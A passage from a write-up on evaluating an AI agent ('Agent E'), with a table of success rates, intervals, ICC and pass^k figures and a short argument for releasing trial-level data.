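| Mean success rate | 60.0% |
| 95% interval, same tasks | 58.2% to 61.8% |
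| 95% interval, new tasks | 54.2% to 65.8%, assuming independent tasks |
| Always solved, mixed, never solved | 84, 68 and 48 tasks, in five trials each |
| ICC | 0.65, corrected for the number of trials |
| Repeat-failure rate | 79%, compared with a mean failure rate of 40% |
| pass^3 | 47%; 95% interval 45% to 49% for the same tasks, 41% to 54% for new ones |
| pass@3 | 72%; 95% interval 70% to 74% for the same tasks, 66% to 78% for new ones |
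| Crashes and timeouts | 21 timeouts counted as failures; 14 equipment crashes repeated, with nine successes; mean 59.1% if all 14 counted as failures |
| Released data | One row per trial: task, run, start time, result, reason for ending, cost and full log |

The 48 tasks that Agent E never solved account for 240 of its 400 failures. They are the obvious place to look for a missing tool or a faulty test, although the agent might solve some of them occasionally if it had more than five trials. The other 160 failures were on tasks that the agent solved at least once.

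Publishing the six counts alone would let a reader check the mean, the ICC, pass^k and both intervals. The reader would need the rows for individual trials to compare Agent E with another agent task by task, or to find out whether the failures on one day had a common cause. The evaluator already has those rows when the last run ends.
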